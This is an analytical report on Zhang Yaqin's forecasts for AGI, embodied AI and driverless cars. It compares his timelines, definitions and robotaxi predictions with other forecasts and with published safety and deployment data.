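# Zhang Yaqin's forecasts of AGI and embodied AI

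## Who Zhang Yaqin is and what he predicted, date by date

Zhang Yaqin (张亚勤, also written Ya-Qin Zhang) is a computer scientist, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu and the founding dean of the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Since 2024 he has said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that outperforms the great majority of people at the great majority of tasks, is fifteen to twenty years away. He expects it to come in three stages, with AI mastering first information (text, images, sound and video), then the physical world of cars and robots (embodied AI), and finally the living body, through brain-computer interfaces and drug design. He has also predicted dates for developments in driverless cars and robots, including that robots will outnumber people by around 2035.

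Zhang worked at Microsoft from 1998 to 2014. According to the World Economic Forum's *Zhang Ya-Qin* profile, his posts there included managing director of the company's Beijing laboratory, Microsoft Research Asia, and chairman of Microsoft China. He was then president of Baidu until 2019, when he retired from the company at 53. He founded AIR (清华大学智能产业研究院) the following year. Since 2018 he has also chaired the industry alliance around Apollo, Baidu's driverless-car programme. AIR reported in its newsletter for the first half of 2024 that he attended an Apollo council meeting as chairman, and that AIR and Baidu had jointly released open-source driving software that runs on real cars.

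Zhang has a stake in the subject he forecasts. By June 2026, ten companies had come out of AIR. *对话张亚勤* (海若镜, 2026), an interview for the Chinese business outlet Anyong Waves (暗涌Waves), puts the money they had raised at about 15 billion yuan and their combined valuation at about 150 billion yuan. The companies include 华深智药, which designs drugs, and 它石智航, which works on robotics. Zhang's teams have also backed ventures in driverless cars and robot simulation. Embodied AI accounts for about a third of the industrial output at AIR's innovation centre in Wuxi, according to *探寻人工智能 2026上线｜杨澜对话张亚勤* (中金在线, 2026), a promotional write-up of Zhang's video interview with the broadcaster Yang Lan.

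Zhang does not talk these companies up much. He told 海若镜 that a number like 150 billion means little and that most of the companies still have to prove themselves. He also expected the number of robot companies to fall from several hundred to perhaps twenty within three or four years. Still, his ties give him a reason to want cars and robots to arrive soon, so his bolder dates for them deserve more suspicion than his late date for AGI. The late date may not be entirely disinterested either, because an institute that works on cars, robots and medicine benefits from a definition under which AGI comes only after all three.

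Zhang takes AI's risks seriously even though he places AGI late. He signed the 22-word statement that ranked AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2023 he refused to sign the open letter calling for a pause in training models stronger than GPT-4, arguing that if one company stopped, others would use the opening to speed up. *时报访谈丨张亚勤院士：任何时候都不能只看AI机会而忽视风险* (2026), a November interview from the newspaper China Economic Times that the portal NetEase (网易) republished, reports both decisions. He also wants developers of the largest models to spend 10% of their research money on studying the risks.

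### The statements

In June 2023 Zhang spoke at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Tianjin. Apollo智能驾驶 (2023), the news account of Baidu's driving programme, summarised his remarks in three points, none of which included a date. One was that ChatGPT was the first software to pass the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Another was that generative AI offered a path to AGI but was not yet AGI.

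At the China Development Forum in Beijing on 24 March 2024, Zhang forecast a large break in the architecture of AI models within five years, or by 2029. 中国发展研究基金会's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), the organisers' summary of the session, reports that he added that the new architecture would still follow scaling laws (the patterns by which models improve as they grow) but need not be a transformer, the design behind most current language models.

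Two Chinese texts from AIR (清华大学智能产业研究院) include a timeline for AGI. One is undated, but Zhang mentions a meeting on "10 March this year" that took place in 2024, so he produced the text later that year. In it, he says AGI may need "ten or even twenty years". He also expects robots to outnumber people within ten years, and expects that in about the same time people will play the piano through a machine that reads their brain waves.

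The other text is the firmest source for the forecast, because Zhang wrote it himself and dated it. He spoke on 6 June 2024 at the Taihu Dialogue in Wuxi, an event that, by the count of Tsinghua AIR (2024), drew over 200 guests and also opened AIR's centre in the city. The paper of the same date and title is *人工智能发展的一些观点* (2024), roughly "Some Views on the Development of AI". In it he puts AGI "within 15–20 years" and gives each of the three stages its own deadline. Each stage ends when AI passes what he calls a new Turing test, meaning that it performs on a par with people in that domain. His driverless-car dates, 2025 and 2030, are in the same paper. (He gave a second speech under the same title exactly a year later, as Tsinghua AIR's *Ya-Qin Zhang* (2025) notes, so a citation of the title alone can mean either one.)

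The record for 2025 is more second-hand. Zhang gave the Chinese newspaper Global Times an interview in March at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the island of Hainan. 陈, in *中国工程院院士张亚勤在博鳌接受《环球时报》专访*, quotes his definition of AGI directly but paraphrases the timetable. Global Times' English article, *AI ushers in fourth industrial revolution* (2025), omits the AGI date but keeps the more startling prediction, about robots.

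On 30 September he discussed AGI with Zhu Min, a former deputy managing director of the International Monetary Fund. The host, Tsinghua University PBC School of Finance, published two slightly different English summaries, neither of which is a transcript. The last stage takes "15–20 years" in *Zhu Min in Dialogue with Zhang Yaqin* (2025) and comes "within 15 to 20 years" in *Min Zhu and Zhang Ya-Qin Discuss the "AI+" Era* (2025). Zhang repeated the estimate of 15 to 20 years at the MEET2026 conference that December.

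In 2026, reporters mostly asked him about robots. In March, the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published an English summary of a video interview he gave to a business channel on the social network Weibo. In June, *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says* (Ge, 2026) paraphrased an interview for the financial news service Yicai, and 海若镜 published the Anyong Waves conversation as an edited transcript. In October, the China Economic Times ran an interview with long direct quotations, available as 网易's *新质策源导刊丨AI的起点和终点是帮助更多人* (2026).

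The table gives each prediction in calendar years, counted from the date he spoke or the article appeared. Wording from Chinese sources is translated.

| Date | Occasion | Record | What he predicted | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, after 10 March | AIR text | 清华大学智能产业研究院, Chinese | AGI in "ten or even twenty years"; robots outnumber people within ten | AGI 2034–2044; robots by 2034 |
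| 6 June 2024 | Taihu Dialogue, Wuxi | Zhang (张), his own paper, Chinese | AGI within 15–20 years; information stage in 0–5, physical in 0–10, biological in 0–20 | AGI 2039–2044; stages by 2029, 2034 and 2044 |
| March 2025 | Boao Forum | 陈, Chinese, partly paraphrase | AGI in 15–20 years; stages in about 5, about 10 and about 15–20; robots may outnumber people in 10 | AGI 2040–2045; stages 2030, 2035 and 2040–2045; robots 2035 |
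| 30 September 2025 | Talk with Zhu Min | Tsinghua University PBC School of Finance, English summary | Stages in about 4, 10 and 15–20 years | 2029, 2035 and 2040–2045 |
| December 2025 | MEET2026 | Speech | AGI in 15–20 years | End of 2040 to end of 2045 |
| March 2026 | Video interview | World Internet Conference, English summary | Robots could outnumber people by around 2035; a two-day working week in about 10 years | 2035; about 2036 |
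| June 2026 | Yicai interview | Ge, English paraphrase | Physical AI reaches its ChatGPT moment in about 5 years; robots may "eventually" outnumber people | About 2031; no year |
| June 2026 | Anyong Waves interview | 海若镜, Chinese, edited transcript | General household robots possibly more than 10 years off | After 2036 |
| October 2026 | China Economic Times interview | 网易, Chinese, direct quotation | Embodied AI in wide use in specific settings in 4–5 years; robots may outnumber people in about 10 | 2030–2031; about 2036 |

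The "ChatGPT moment" in the June 2026 row is when a technology first works well enough for the public to see that it works. That is a lower bar than the new Turing test, so a ChatGPT moment for physical AI around 2031 is consistent with a physical stage that ends around 2035.

### The sliding window

When Zhang said "fifteen to twenty years" in June 2024, he was predicting a date between mid-2039 and mid-2044. When he repeated it in December 2025, the window became the end of 2040 to the end of 2045, eighteen months later than before. To keep the original window, he would have had to say "thirteen and a half to eighteen and a half years" in December 2025.

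The slide is easy to overstate, mainly because "fifteen to twenty" years is a round figure, and people don't adjust round figures precisely as time passes. The two windows also overlap by about three and a half years, from the end of 2040 to the middle of 2044, so AGI in 2042 would fit both. Still, by repeating the figure without counting down, Zhang moved the date later, whether or not he meant to. He did so over a period in which AI improved quickly, when one might have expected the date to come closer.

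A change in his wording matters more for scoring him. In the 2024 paper, the wording is "within 15–20 years" (15–20年内), and the stages are given as 0–5, 0–10 and 0–20 years. Read literally, these are deadlines, and AGI in 2030 would meet them comfortably. In the Boao interview, AGI "needs" 15 to 20 years (需要15至20年), which is an estimate of how long the work will take and would be badly wrong if AGI arrived in 2030. He probably means the second, because a deadline would not need a lower figure of 15, and he has described the stages as a sequence in which the biological one comes last. But the Boao timetable is the reporter's paraphrase, and the two summaries of the Zhu Min talk disagree on whether the figure is a deadline or an estimate, so the evidence that he means an estimate is weaker than the number of repetitions suggests.

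Zhang shortened his estimate for the information stage from up to five years in June 2024 to about four in September 2025, and both estimates point to 2029. In between, at Boao, he said about five years, which points to 2030. Over the same period, he kept the physical stage ten years away and the biological stage at most twenty. He seems to have adjusted only the stage where progress was easiest to see.

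Zhang's prediction that robots will outnumber people looks steadier than his AGI forecast. Its target was 2034 in the undated AIR text, 2035 at Boao, "around 2035" in March 2026 and about 2036 in October 2026, a drift of about two years at most. The target held still only in March 2026, when he named the year, which he never did for AGI in any of these statements. By October he was back to "about 10 years", which moved the target later again. The June interview is less specific than either, since Ge writes that Zhang expects robots to outnumber people "eventually".

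Zhang has said little since December 2025 to indicate whether his AGI date has changed. Ge's article gives no AGI date, and neither does 中金在线's write-up of the Yang Lan interview, where the closest he comes is saying that computing power should keep growing on its current trend for at least five years. At an Intel conference on 22 September 2026, he made several forecasts about the shape of the industry, including that 80% of large models would have openly available weights. 财新网's *张亚勤：AI智能分布将出现三类二八分化* (2026) reports that all of them will happen "in the future". In the October interview, he described the three kinds of intelligence merging but again gave no year for AGI.

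In November, Zhang told the China Economic Times that advances in AI programming had brought about "recursive self-improvement", in which each generation of models does most of the work of building the next and people do less and less. 网易 quotes him as calling this both great progress and a great risk. He did not say in the interview that it would bring AGI sooner than 2040.

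## Why he puts AGI fifteen to twenty years away, and how that compares with progress since

Zhang's AGI date depends more on how he defines AGI than on how fast he thinks AI is improving. He told 陈 at Boao in March 2025 that AGI means surpassing the great majority of people at the great majority of tasks, which he put at over 95%. By June 2025 he had raised the figure to 99%. The tasks include physical and biological ones, so an AI that did only desk work, even at expert level, would not qualify. AGI therefore has to wait for all three of his stages, which he puts at about 5 years for information, about 10 for the physical world and 15 to 20 for biology. The biological stage sets the date because it takes longest.

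Zhang's figures for digital AI alone would suggest a much earlier date. In his editorial *抓住人工智能大机遇* (2025), for the Chinese journal 科技导报, he wrote that the length of task AI can handle doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would double almost 26 times in fifteen years, going from one hour to about six thousand years. Nobody expects the trend to last that long, but slow progress on office work is clearly not why he puts AGI fifteen to twenty years away.

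The three-part scheme also predates the chatbots, though Zhang added the dates later. He told 海若镜 in June 2026 that he had divided intelligence into digital, physical and biological kinds ten years earlier, which would be around 2016.

### What the definition requires

Because Zhang measures AI against a percentage of people, his bar is low for specialist work and high for ordinary physical work, where AI is weaker. A machine with modest surgical skill would beat 95% of people at taking out an appendix, since hardly anyone can do it, but it would have to be very good to beat 95% of people at folding a shirt, which nearly everyone can do. Moving from 95% to 99% raises the bar considerably for folding shirts and hardly at all for surgery. If the percentage applies to tasks as well as to people, the change also reduces the share of tasks a machine may fail from 5% to 1%, though Zhang has not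 explained how to count tasks.

The definition may not need a biological stage. Being connected to a brain implant has no human standard of performance for a machine to surpass. People do design drugs, but much of that work happens at a computer or a laboratory bench, which the information and physical stages would cover. By Zhang's dates, AI would finish those two stages around 2035, and it might already beat most people at most tasks by then, or come close. The biological stage adds another five to ten years, and he hasn't explained why AGI requires it.

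The biological stage is also the vaguest. In the undated text that 清华大学智能产业研究院 published, Zhang expected products within ten years that would let people write, pour coffee or climb rocks with artificial limbs controlled by brain signals. He also suggested there that silicon and carbon life might merge into a new form in fifty or a hundred years. His twenty-year deadline falls between the two, and it is hard to tell what would have to exist by then for the forecast to be right.

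Zhang does not always use this definition. In the 2025 editorial he used "AGI" for general-purpose agents, meaning autonomous and adaptable systems that change from tools into "intelligent partners". He did not require a body or a link to living tissue, so AGI in that sense could arrive long before 2040.

In his conversation with Zhu Min, Zhang described another gap using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive System 1 thinking and slow, deliberate System 2 thinking. Tsinghua University's PBC School of Finance reports that he thinks AI is still mostly at the System 2 stage and lacks clear algorithms for intuition, emotion and consciousness. But a machine could outperform people at nearly every task without being conscious, so under a task-based definition of AGI, it's unclear whether this gap adds any years to his forecast.

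Zhang's forecasts are hard to score because he shifts between deadlines and estimates. If the stages in his 2024 paper are deadlines, none can be missed before June 2029. In December 2025 he loosened the wording again, saying that AGI "may take" fifteen to twenty years.

### The new Turing test

Zhang wanted a new version of the Turing test because he believed ChatGPT had already passed the original, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A typed conversation is also a poor test of whether a model can make a convincing film or a robot can clear a table.

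Many others thought the same. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a new standard test in which an AI would be given $100,000 to see whether it could make $1 million. Li, Yin and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Four Most Basic Elements In Machine Cognition* that the widespread use of ChatGPT had "normalized" the conversational test, and they listed an "embodied Turing test" among their keywords.

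For the information stage, Zhang says his test covers understanding and generating language, images, sound and video. In the statements in the table above, he gives no protocol for the test, such as judges, a time limit or a pass mark. He also doesn't say whether the machine has to match an average person or a professional. He gives a number only for driverless cars, which need a safety record at least ten times better than that of human drivers.

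Andrew Ng, who was Baidu's chief scientist while Zhang was its president, proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). A judge sets several days of work, which the candidate does through an ordinary computer with internet access. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. The test doesn't require a body, so a machine could pass it and still be two stages short of AGI on Zhang's scheme.

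### Digital AI against the 2029 deadline

Zhang predicts that the information stage will arrive in 2029 or 2030, depending on which statement one counts from. There is no protocol for testing this forecast, so one can only compare it with tests that other people have run.

The old Turing test fits his account less well than he suggested. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was the person. When the researchers had told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a character, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual person. Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* described the model as strikingly successful at fooling people.

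Without the instruction to play a character, GPT-4.5 scored 36% and GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, scored 21%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%. So Zhang was probably premature when he said in 2023 that ChatGPT had passed the test, though machines comfortably passed this version of it two years later.

Paid work is a harder standard. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Many of the projects involve images, video or sound, so the index covers much of what Zhang includes in the information stage. That score is over a year old, though, and stronger models have come out since. OpenAI released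 GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and it has expanded people's idea of what AI can do, according to the introduction to 甲子光年's roundtable *对话智谱、银河通用、光轮、滴普* (2026).

Whether AI has finished the information stage depends on whom one compares it with. Zhang told 陈 in 2025 that AI was already close to or above the human average on many tasks. Most people could not complete a freelance architecture project, so a model could fail most such projects by a professional's standard and still be ahead of 95% of the population. If Zhang means parity with the general population, the 2029 deadline looks easy to meet and perhaps too cautious. If he means parity with people who do the work for a living, it is much harder to meet.

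Zhang told the China Economic Times in October 2026 that AI had improved fastest in programming, video and mathematics because their data are plentiful and structured, results are easy to verify, and the whole cycle of trial and correction can take place inside a computer. In the interview, which 网易 republished, he named coding agents as the biggest advance of 2025 and said that AI could now solve hard mathematical problems. His explanation for digital AI's rapid progress is sensible, and it suggests why the later stages might not progress as quickly.

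### The end of the transformer

In a heading in the 2024 paper, Zhang also predicted that the transformer, diffusion and autoregressive approaches to AI "will" be overturned within five years, but in the text underneath he wrote only that they "may" be.

A transformer is a neural network that works out how the parts of its input relate to each other. An autoregressive model predicts each piece of its output from the pieces before it. A diffusion model starts from random noise and cleans it up in steps until it has an image or a video. The three can be combined. Most chatbots are transformers that generate text autoregressively, and many image generators are transformers that work by diffusion. A new kind of network could replace the transformer without replacing autoregression, and Zhang did not say whether that would count.

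He expected a change because large models are inefficient. In the text from 清华大学智能产业研究院, he noted that the human brain has 86 billion neurons and runs on less than 20 watts, and guessed that large models are at least 1,000 times less efficient. He attributed part of this gap to models using the whole network to answer every question, while a brain uses only a small part of itself. In the paper, he called for a hundredfold improvement and expected it to need a new family of algorithms, including world models (which predict how an environment will change) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

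Half of the five years had passed by December 2026, and the transformer had not been replaced. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (智源研究院), said at the academy's June 2026 conference that current AI is built on the transformer. According to 环球网's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026), he described finding a stronger and more efficient structure as future work. His remark was general, but more direct evidence is scarce because the laboratories with the strongest models publish little about their designs.

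Engineers have fixed part of what Zhang complained about without abandoning the transformer. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) but uses only about 37 billion of them for each piece of text. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next went further in 2025 and replaced the usual attention mechanism in three quarters of its layers with one that needs less computation. One could call a hybrid like that a "large break" in architecture, Zhang's milder wording in March 2024, but it's a stretch to say it overturns anything.

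By late 2025 Zhang had softened this prediction. In the editorial he listed non-transformer architectures among the things Chinese developers would explore to get past current bottlenecks, but he gave no deadline. The original prediction runs until mid-2029, though the transformer currently looks likelier to be gradually modified than replaced.

### Other people's dates

Zhang's 2040 to 2045 looks very late beside other forecasts, but much of the gap disappears once one checks what each forecaster is predicting.

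Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive and Zhang's former boss, said in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. NBC Bay Area quotes him defining it as a computer "as smart as a human", or sometimes smarter, a definition that requires neither a body nor brain implants. He thought the best models then available were far from that level and said that nobody knew how to reach it. Li was therefore more pessimistic than Zhang about digital AI, even though his AGI date sounds earlier. Zhang expected AI to match humans in language, images, sound and video within five years, and so far his forecast for digital AI has been more accurate than Li's.

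Huang Tiejun uses a scale of levels that he first presented in 2024. Level 1 is superhuman cognition, which he said in June 2026 was happening now. Level 2 is superhuman embodiment, which he expects around 2035, and Levels 3 and 4 are consciousness and self-awareness. The 2035 date resembles Zhang's for the physical stage, but Huang means robots that exceed people, while Zhang means robots that match them. In 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), Huang gave two to three years for robots to reach human level in everyday work, provided that researchers solve problems with physical common sense and energy use. That would be 2028 or 2029, about six years before Zhang's date.

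*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a much shorter timeline. In it, AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The group defines superintelligence by cognitive tasks, so an AI could reach it without being able to do physical tasks such as folding a shirt.

Comparing 2027 with 2040 therefore exaggerates the disagreement. What the AI Futures Project describes is closest to Zhang's information stage, which he expects by about 2029. Even that comparison isn't exact, because beating top experts is much harder than matching people. Zhang could accept that AI will outdo every researcher at computer work by 2028 and still keep his AGI date, if he still expected robots and biology to take as long as he did before.

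### Whether AGI needs a body

The best argument for Zhang's definition is that a general intelligence should be able to do the range of work people do, including cooking, nursing and building. An AI that could do none of these would leave a large part of human work untouched. Peng, Han and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Tong Test* that AGI should be evaluated through physical and social interaction in a changing environment. Huang similarly thinks that a machine needs sight, touch and other senses to build an adequate model of the physical world, and that real intelligence can't consist of manipulating symbols apart from that world.

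However, we don't think a person who loses the use of their limbs becomes less intelligent. A definition that includes the body measures what a machine can do in the world, which also depends on motors, batteries and prices. It is the right definition for forecasting when robots will do the housework, but a poor guide to when AI might become dangerous or transform science, since a system without a body could do both. His forecast of AGI in fifteen to twenty years therefore doesn't mean that nothing drastic will happen before 2040.

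A bigger problem for Zhang's date is that the stages may not be independent. If AI becomes good enough at research, it could speed up work on robots and medicine, so finishing the information stage early would bring the others forward. According to 甲子光年, some people in the industry already suspect that language models are absorbing everything else and that physical AI is just a subset of them. Zhang's scheme doesn't account for one stage speeding up another, and he gave no new date when he discussed recursive self-improvement.

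The Chinese robot maker Unitree is trying to make the link work. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, described the plan in August 2026, according to *王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”最快两三年到来* (高, 2026). Engineers set the rules and supply the tools. An AI agent then looks up recent papers and open-source projects and writes code to control a robot, which it tries first in simulation and then on a real machine. People and AI models score the result, the score goes back to the agent, and the cycle repeats. The plan appeals to Wang because the robots would improve whenever the underlying language models did, which he says happens every month. He was speaking the day after Unitree listed on the stock market, and the design was still in progress. He admitted that the company's robots were still less efficient than people at simple assembly.

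Zhang would probably answer that research is only part of the delay. In his October interview he said that feedback from the physical world arrives at the speed of atoms, and better code does not change how long a robot takes to pick up a cup. A company can avoid some of this delay by simulating the task or buying a thousand robots. Biology offers fewer shortcuts. A clinical trial that follows patients for three years takes three years regardless of how the drug was designed, and surgeons can't test brain implants on a thousand people overnight. Automated research would probably shorten the physical stage more than the biological one, which sets his date for AGI.

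## His driverless-car predictions for 2025 and 2030

Driving is the only part of the physical stage for which Zhang gave both dates and a number, so it is the easiest part of his forecast to check. In his June 2024 paper, he predicted that driverless cars would likely be the first embodied AI to pass his new Turing test of parity with people. He predicted that in 2025 they would drive as well as an experienced human in one large city with complex traffic, which he called their ChatGPT moment. By 2030, he predicted, they would be mainstream, with L4 ability in 10% of new cars. L4, or level 4, means that a car drives itself within a defined area or set of conditions, with no human ready to take over.

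### The bar and the reasons

To pass Zhang's test, a driverless car must be at least ten times safer than human drivers, which he equates with being a "good driver" (好司机). It must also drive naturally and suit its passengers' habits, like an "old hand" (老司机).

His 2025 prediction mentions only the "old hand" (老司机), so read strictly, it doesn't promise a tenfold safety gain by that year. The tenfold figure is part of the new Turing test, which he hoped cars would pass within about five years, or by mid-2029. But 老司机 is also the everyday Chinese word for any experienced driver, and nobody would use it for someone who kept crashing, so safety is still relevant to judging the 2025 prediction.

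Zhang expected large AI models to solve the problem of rare events. A car might drive for years without seeing a mattress fall off a lorry, so road recordings contain few examples to learn from. Generative models can produce artificial examples, and a model with some common sense may cope with scenes that were not in its training data. He also expected one end-to-end model, which turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, to replace the many single-task models. Cars would combine cameras with lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and other sensors, so that each could make up for the others' weaknesses. Roadside equipment would add to safety, but every car had to be able to drive without it.

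Developers have taken up much of this. The Chinese robotaxi company Pony AI trains its software by trial and reward in simulated traffic. In its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), the company argues that only this kind of training can take a system beyond what human driving data contain. Its competitor WeRide has delivered more than 100,000 copies of an end-to-end system, according to *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). But the cars that use it still need a human driver, so these deliveries are weak evidence that the approach works without one.

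### Driverless rides since 2025

In December 2025 Zhang said driverless cars had reached their ChatGPT moment. He isn't a neutral judge, given his ties to Baidu's driving programme, but the growth was real. Alphabet's Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go (萝卜快跑), reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025, or roughly 240,000 a week. 2025 is a defensible date if a ChatGPT moment only requires that the public can see the technology working.

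The services have kept growing since. By September 2026 the public could use Waymo in 14 American cities, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In California alone, Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides that month, or about 357,000 a week. Citing the state regulator's data, Hubbard (2026) adds in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles.

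Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) reports that Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, and WeRide had more than 2,300 a month later, about 600 of them in the Middle East.

*百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reported that Apollo Go's "footprint" had reached 30 cities by October, including some, such as London and Hong Kong, where it was still only testing. Its cars covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter. Waymo lists fewer cities, but its published totals imply about 80 million kilometres a quarter in the first half of the year.

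### Whether the cars are ten times safer

Being ten times safer means having 90% fewer crashes per mile. Whether driverless cars meet that bar depends mainly on which crashes one counts.

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by car insurers. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The researchers compared 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same cities and years, according to Lewinsky, in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*.

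Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to the figures in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo was therefore about three times safer, not ten. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the researchers reviewed 736 crash reports, but 1.28 crashes per million miles over 50 million miles is only about 64 crashes, so the sample is smaller than it sounds.

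The result varies a lot by city, which matters because Zhang's prediction was about a single city with complex traffic. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) cautions that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as reportable. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, though the sample was small, as Axios noted in *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The data all end in 2024, a year before the date Zhang named.

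Waymo's own analyses are more recent and more favorable. Waymo compares the crash rate of its driverless cars with that of human drivers on surface streets rather than freeways. The table gives the main results as multiples.

| Study and period | Who ran it | Crashes counted | Reduction | Times safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million miles, 2021–2024 | IIHS | Police-reportable | 68% | 3.2 |
| Same | IIHS | Any injury | 81% | 5.3 |
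| About 171 million miles, to December 2025 | Waymo | Any injury | 82% | 5.6 |
| Same | Waymo | Serious injury or death | 92% | 12.5 |
| 270 million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Any injury | 82% | 5.6 |
| Same | Waymo | Serious injury or death | 95% | 20 |

Waymo passes the tenfold bar for the worst crashes, and by its own figures it had done so by the end of 2025. It falls well short for injury crashes in general, where IIHS and Waymo both find an improvement of between five and six times. The improvement is larger for some kinds of crash. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, and IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers. Zhang never specified which crashes he meant.

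The figure for serious injuries rests on very few crashes. Waymo estimated that its cars, driving just over 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. Over 171 million miles, that implies they had roughly three such crashes where human drivers would have had about forty. With two more, the cars would have been less than ten times safer. The figure rose again over the next 100 million miles, so it probably isn't due to chance, but "twenty times safer" is too precise for so few crashes.

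Waymo paid for this work, though outsiders have checked some of it. The journal Traffic Injury Prevention accepted an earlier Waymo study of 56.7 million miles. eWeek reports that the study found an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries, which is less than a tenfold reduction. Quartz (2026) mentions a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re and notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

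Another difficulty is that average human crash rates include drivers who are drunk, sleepy or looking at their phones. That average is a reasonable baseline for "ten times safer than human drivers", but it's too easy a test of the 2025 prediction, which was about matching an experienced driver. An alert driver with twenty years' practice presumably crashes less than average, but none of these studies measures how much less.

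Insurance prices give a rough check on robotaxi safety in China, where the comparison is with taxis, whose drivers are mostly experienced. Pony AI says insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. The discount is informative because insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk. But a premium also covers repairs and overheads, so it can't be converted directly into a crash rate. According to 杨, Baidu's latest results mention an "excellent" safety record but give no crash rate, so the strongest safety evidence for Zhang's prediction comes from an American company with no connection to him.

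The half of the test about driving like an old hand is harder to measure. Cars that brake unexpectedly tend to get hit from behind, so the rate of rear-end collisions is one clue. IIHS found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often than human-driven cars, which suggests that Waymo cars do not drive very strangely. But crash rates do not capture some failures that an experienced driver would avoid. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Zhang expected common-sense reasoning to handle rare events like this.

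### Yu Qian's objection

Yu Qian (于骞), chairman of the Chinese driving-software company QCraft (轻舟智航) and a former Waymo employee, is much less optimistic than Zhang. In June 2026 he told the newspaper China Securities Journal (中国证券报) that AI had almost entered the AGI era in the digital world, but that it still drove far worse than a human. He said companies must not roll out robotaxis widely before the technology is ready, and that reliable large-scale services were still some way off. The same month, Zhang told 海若镜 that the technical difficulties of driverless cars were basically solved and that mostly engineering and business problems remained.

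Part of the disagreement is about what counts as driving. A person who learned to drive in Wuhan can rent a car in Norway and manage, while a robotaxi works only where its operator has prepared and licensed it. If driving includes handling unfamiliar places, Yu is right. But Zhang's 2025 prediction needed only one large city to come true, and Waymo's record in Los Angeles is hard to reconcile with "far below" human level.

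Yu also has commercial reasons for his view. QCraft's driver-assistance system is in more than a million cars, but its robotaxis were only due to begin a small pilot in 2026. He also rejects more sensors as the answer, because he thinks Waymo's early reliance on many expensive ones made its cars too costly to deploy widely. QCraft's planned robotaxi uses the same equipment as an ordinary production car. If he is right about cost, Zhang's preference for several kinds of sensor could make the cars safer in 2025 but also make it harder to reach the 10% target in 2030.

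### Ten per cent of new cars

Zhang's 2030 prediction depends on the difference between L4 and the systems that carmakers already sell in large numbers. An L2 car can steer and brake, but its driver has to watch the road at all times. In an L3 car, the driver may look away in certain conditions but must take over when the system signals. Companies use labels such as "L2++" for driver assistance that works on city streets. This sounds close to L4, but the driver is still responsible. WeRide has about 4,100 L4 vehicles, including buses and street sweepers, and has delivered more than 100,000 L2++ and L3 systems.

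The robotaxi fleets give a rough idea of the L4 share of new cars. Waymo, Pony AI and WeRide have about 9,000 robotaxis between them, including cars from earlier years. If all operators together put 20,000 new L4 cars on the road in 2026, a generous assumption, those would make up 0.025% of the about 80 million new cars sold worldwide each year.

Ten per cent of new cars would be 8 million, 400 times the estimate for 2026. To get there by 2030, the number of new L4 cars would have to grow about 4.5-fold every year for four years. If the true figure for 2026 is 10,000, it would have to grow more than fivefold each year. Even then, L4 cars would make up less than 1% of all cars on the road in 2030.

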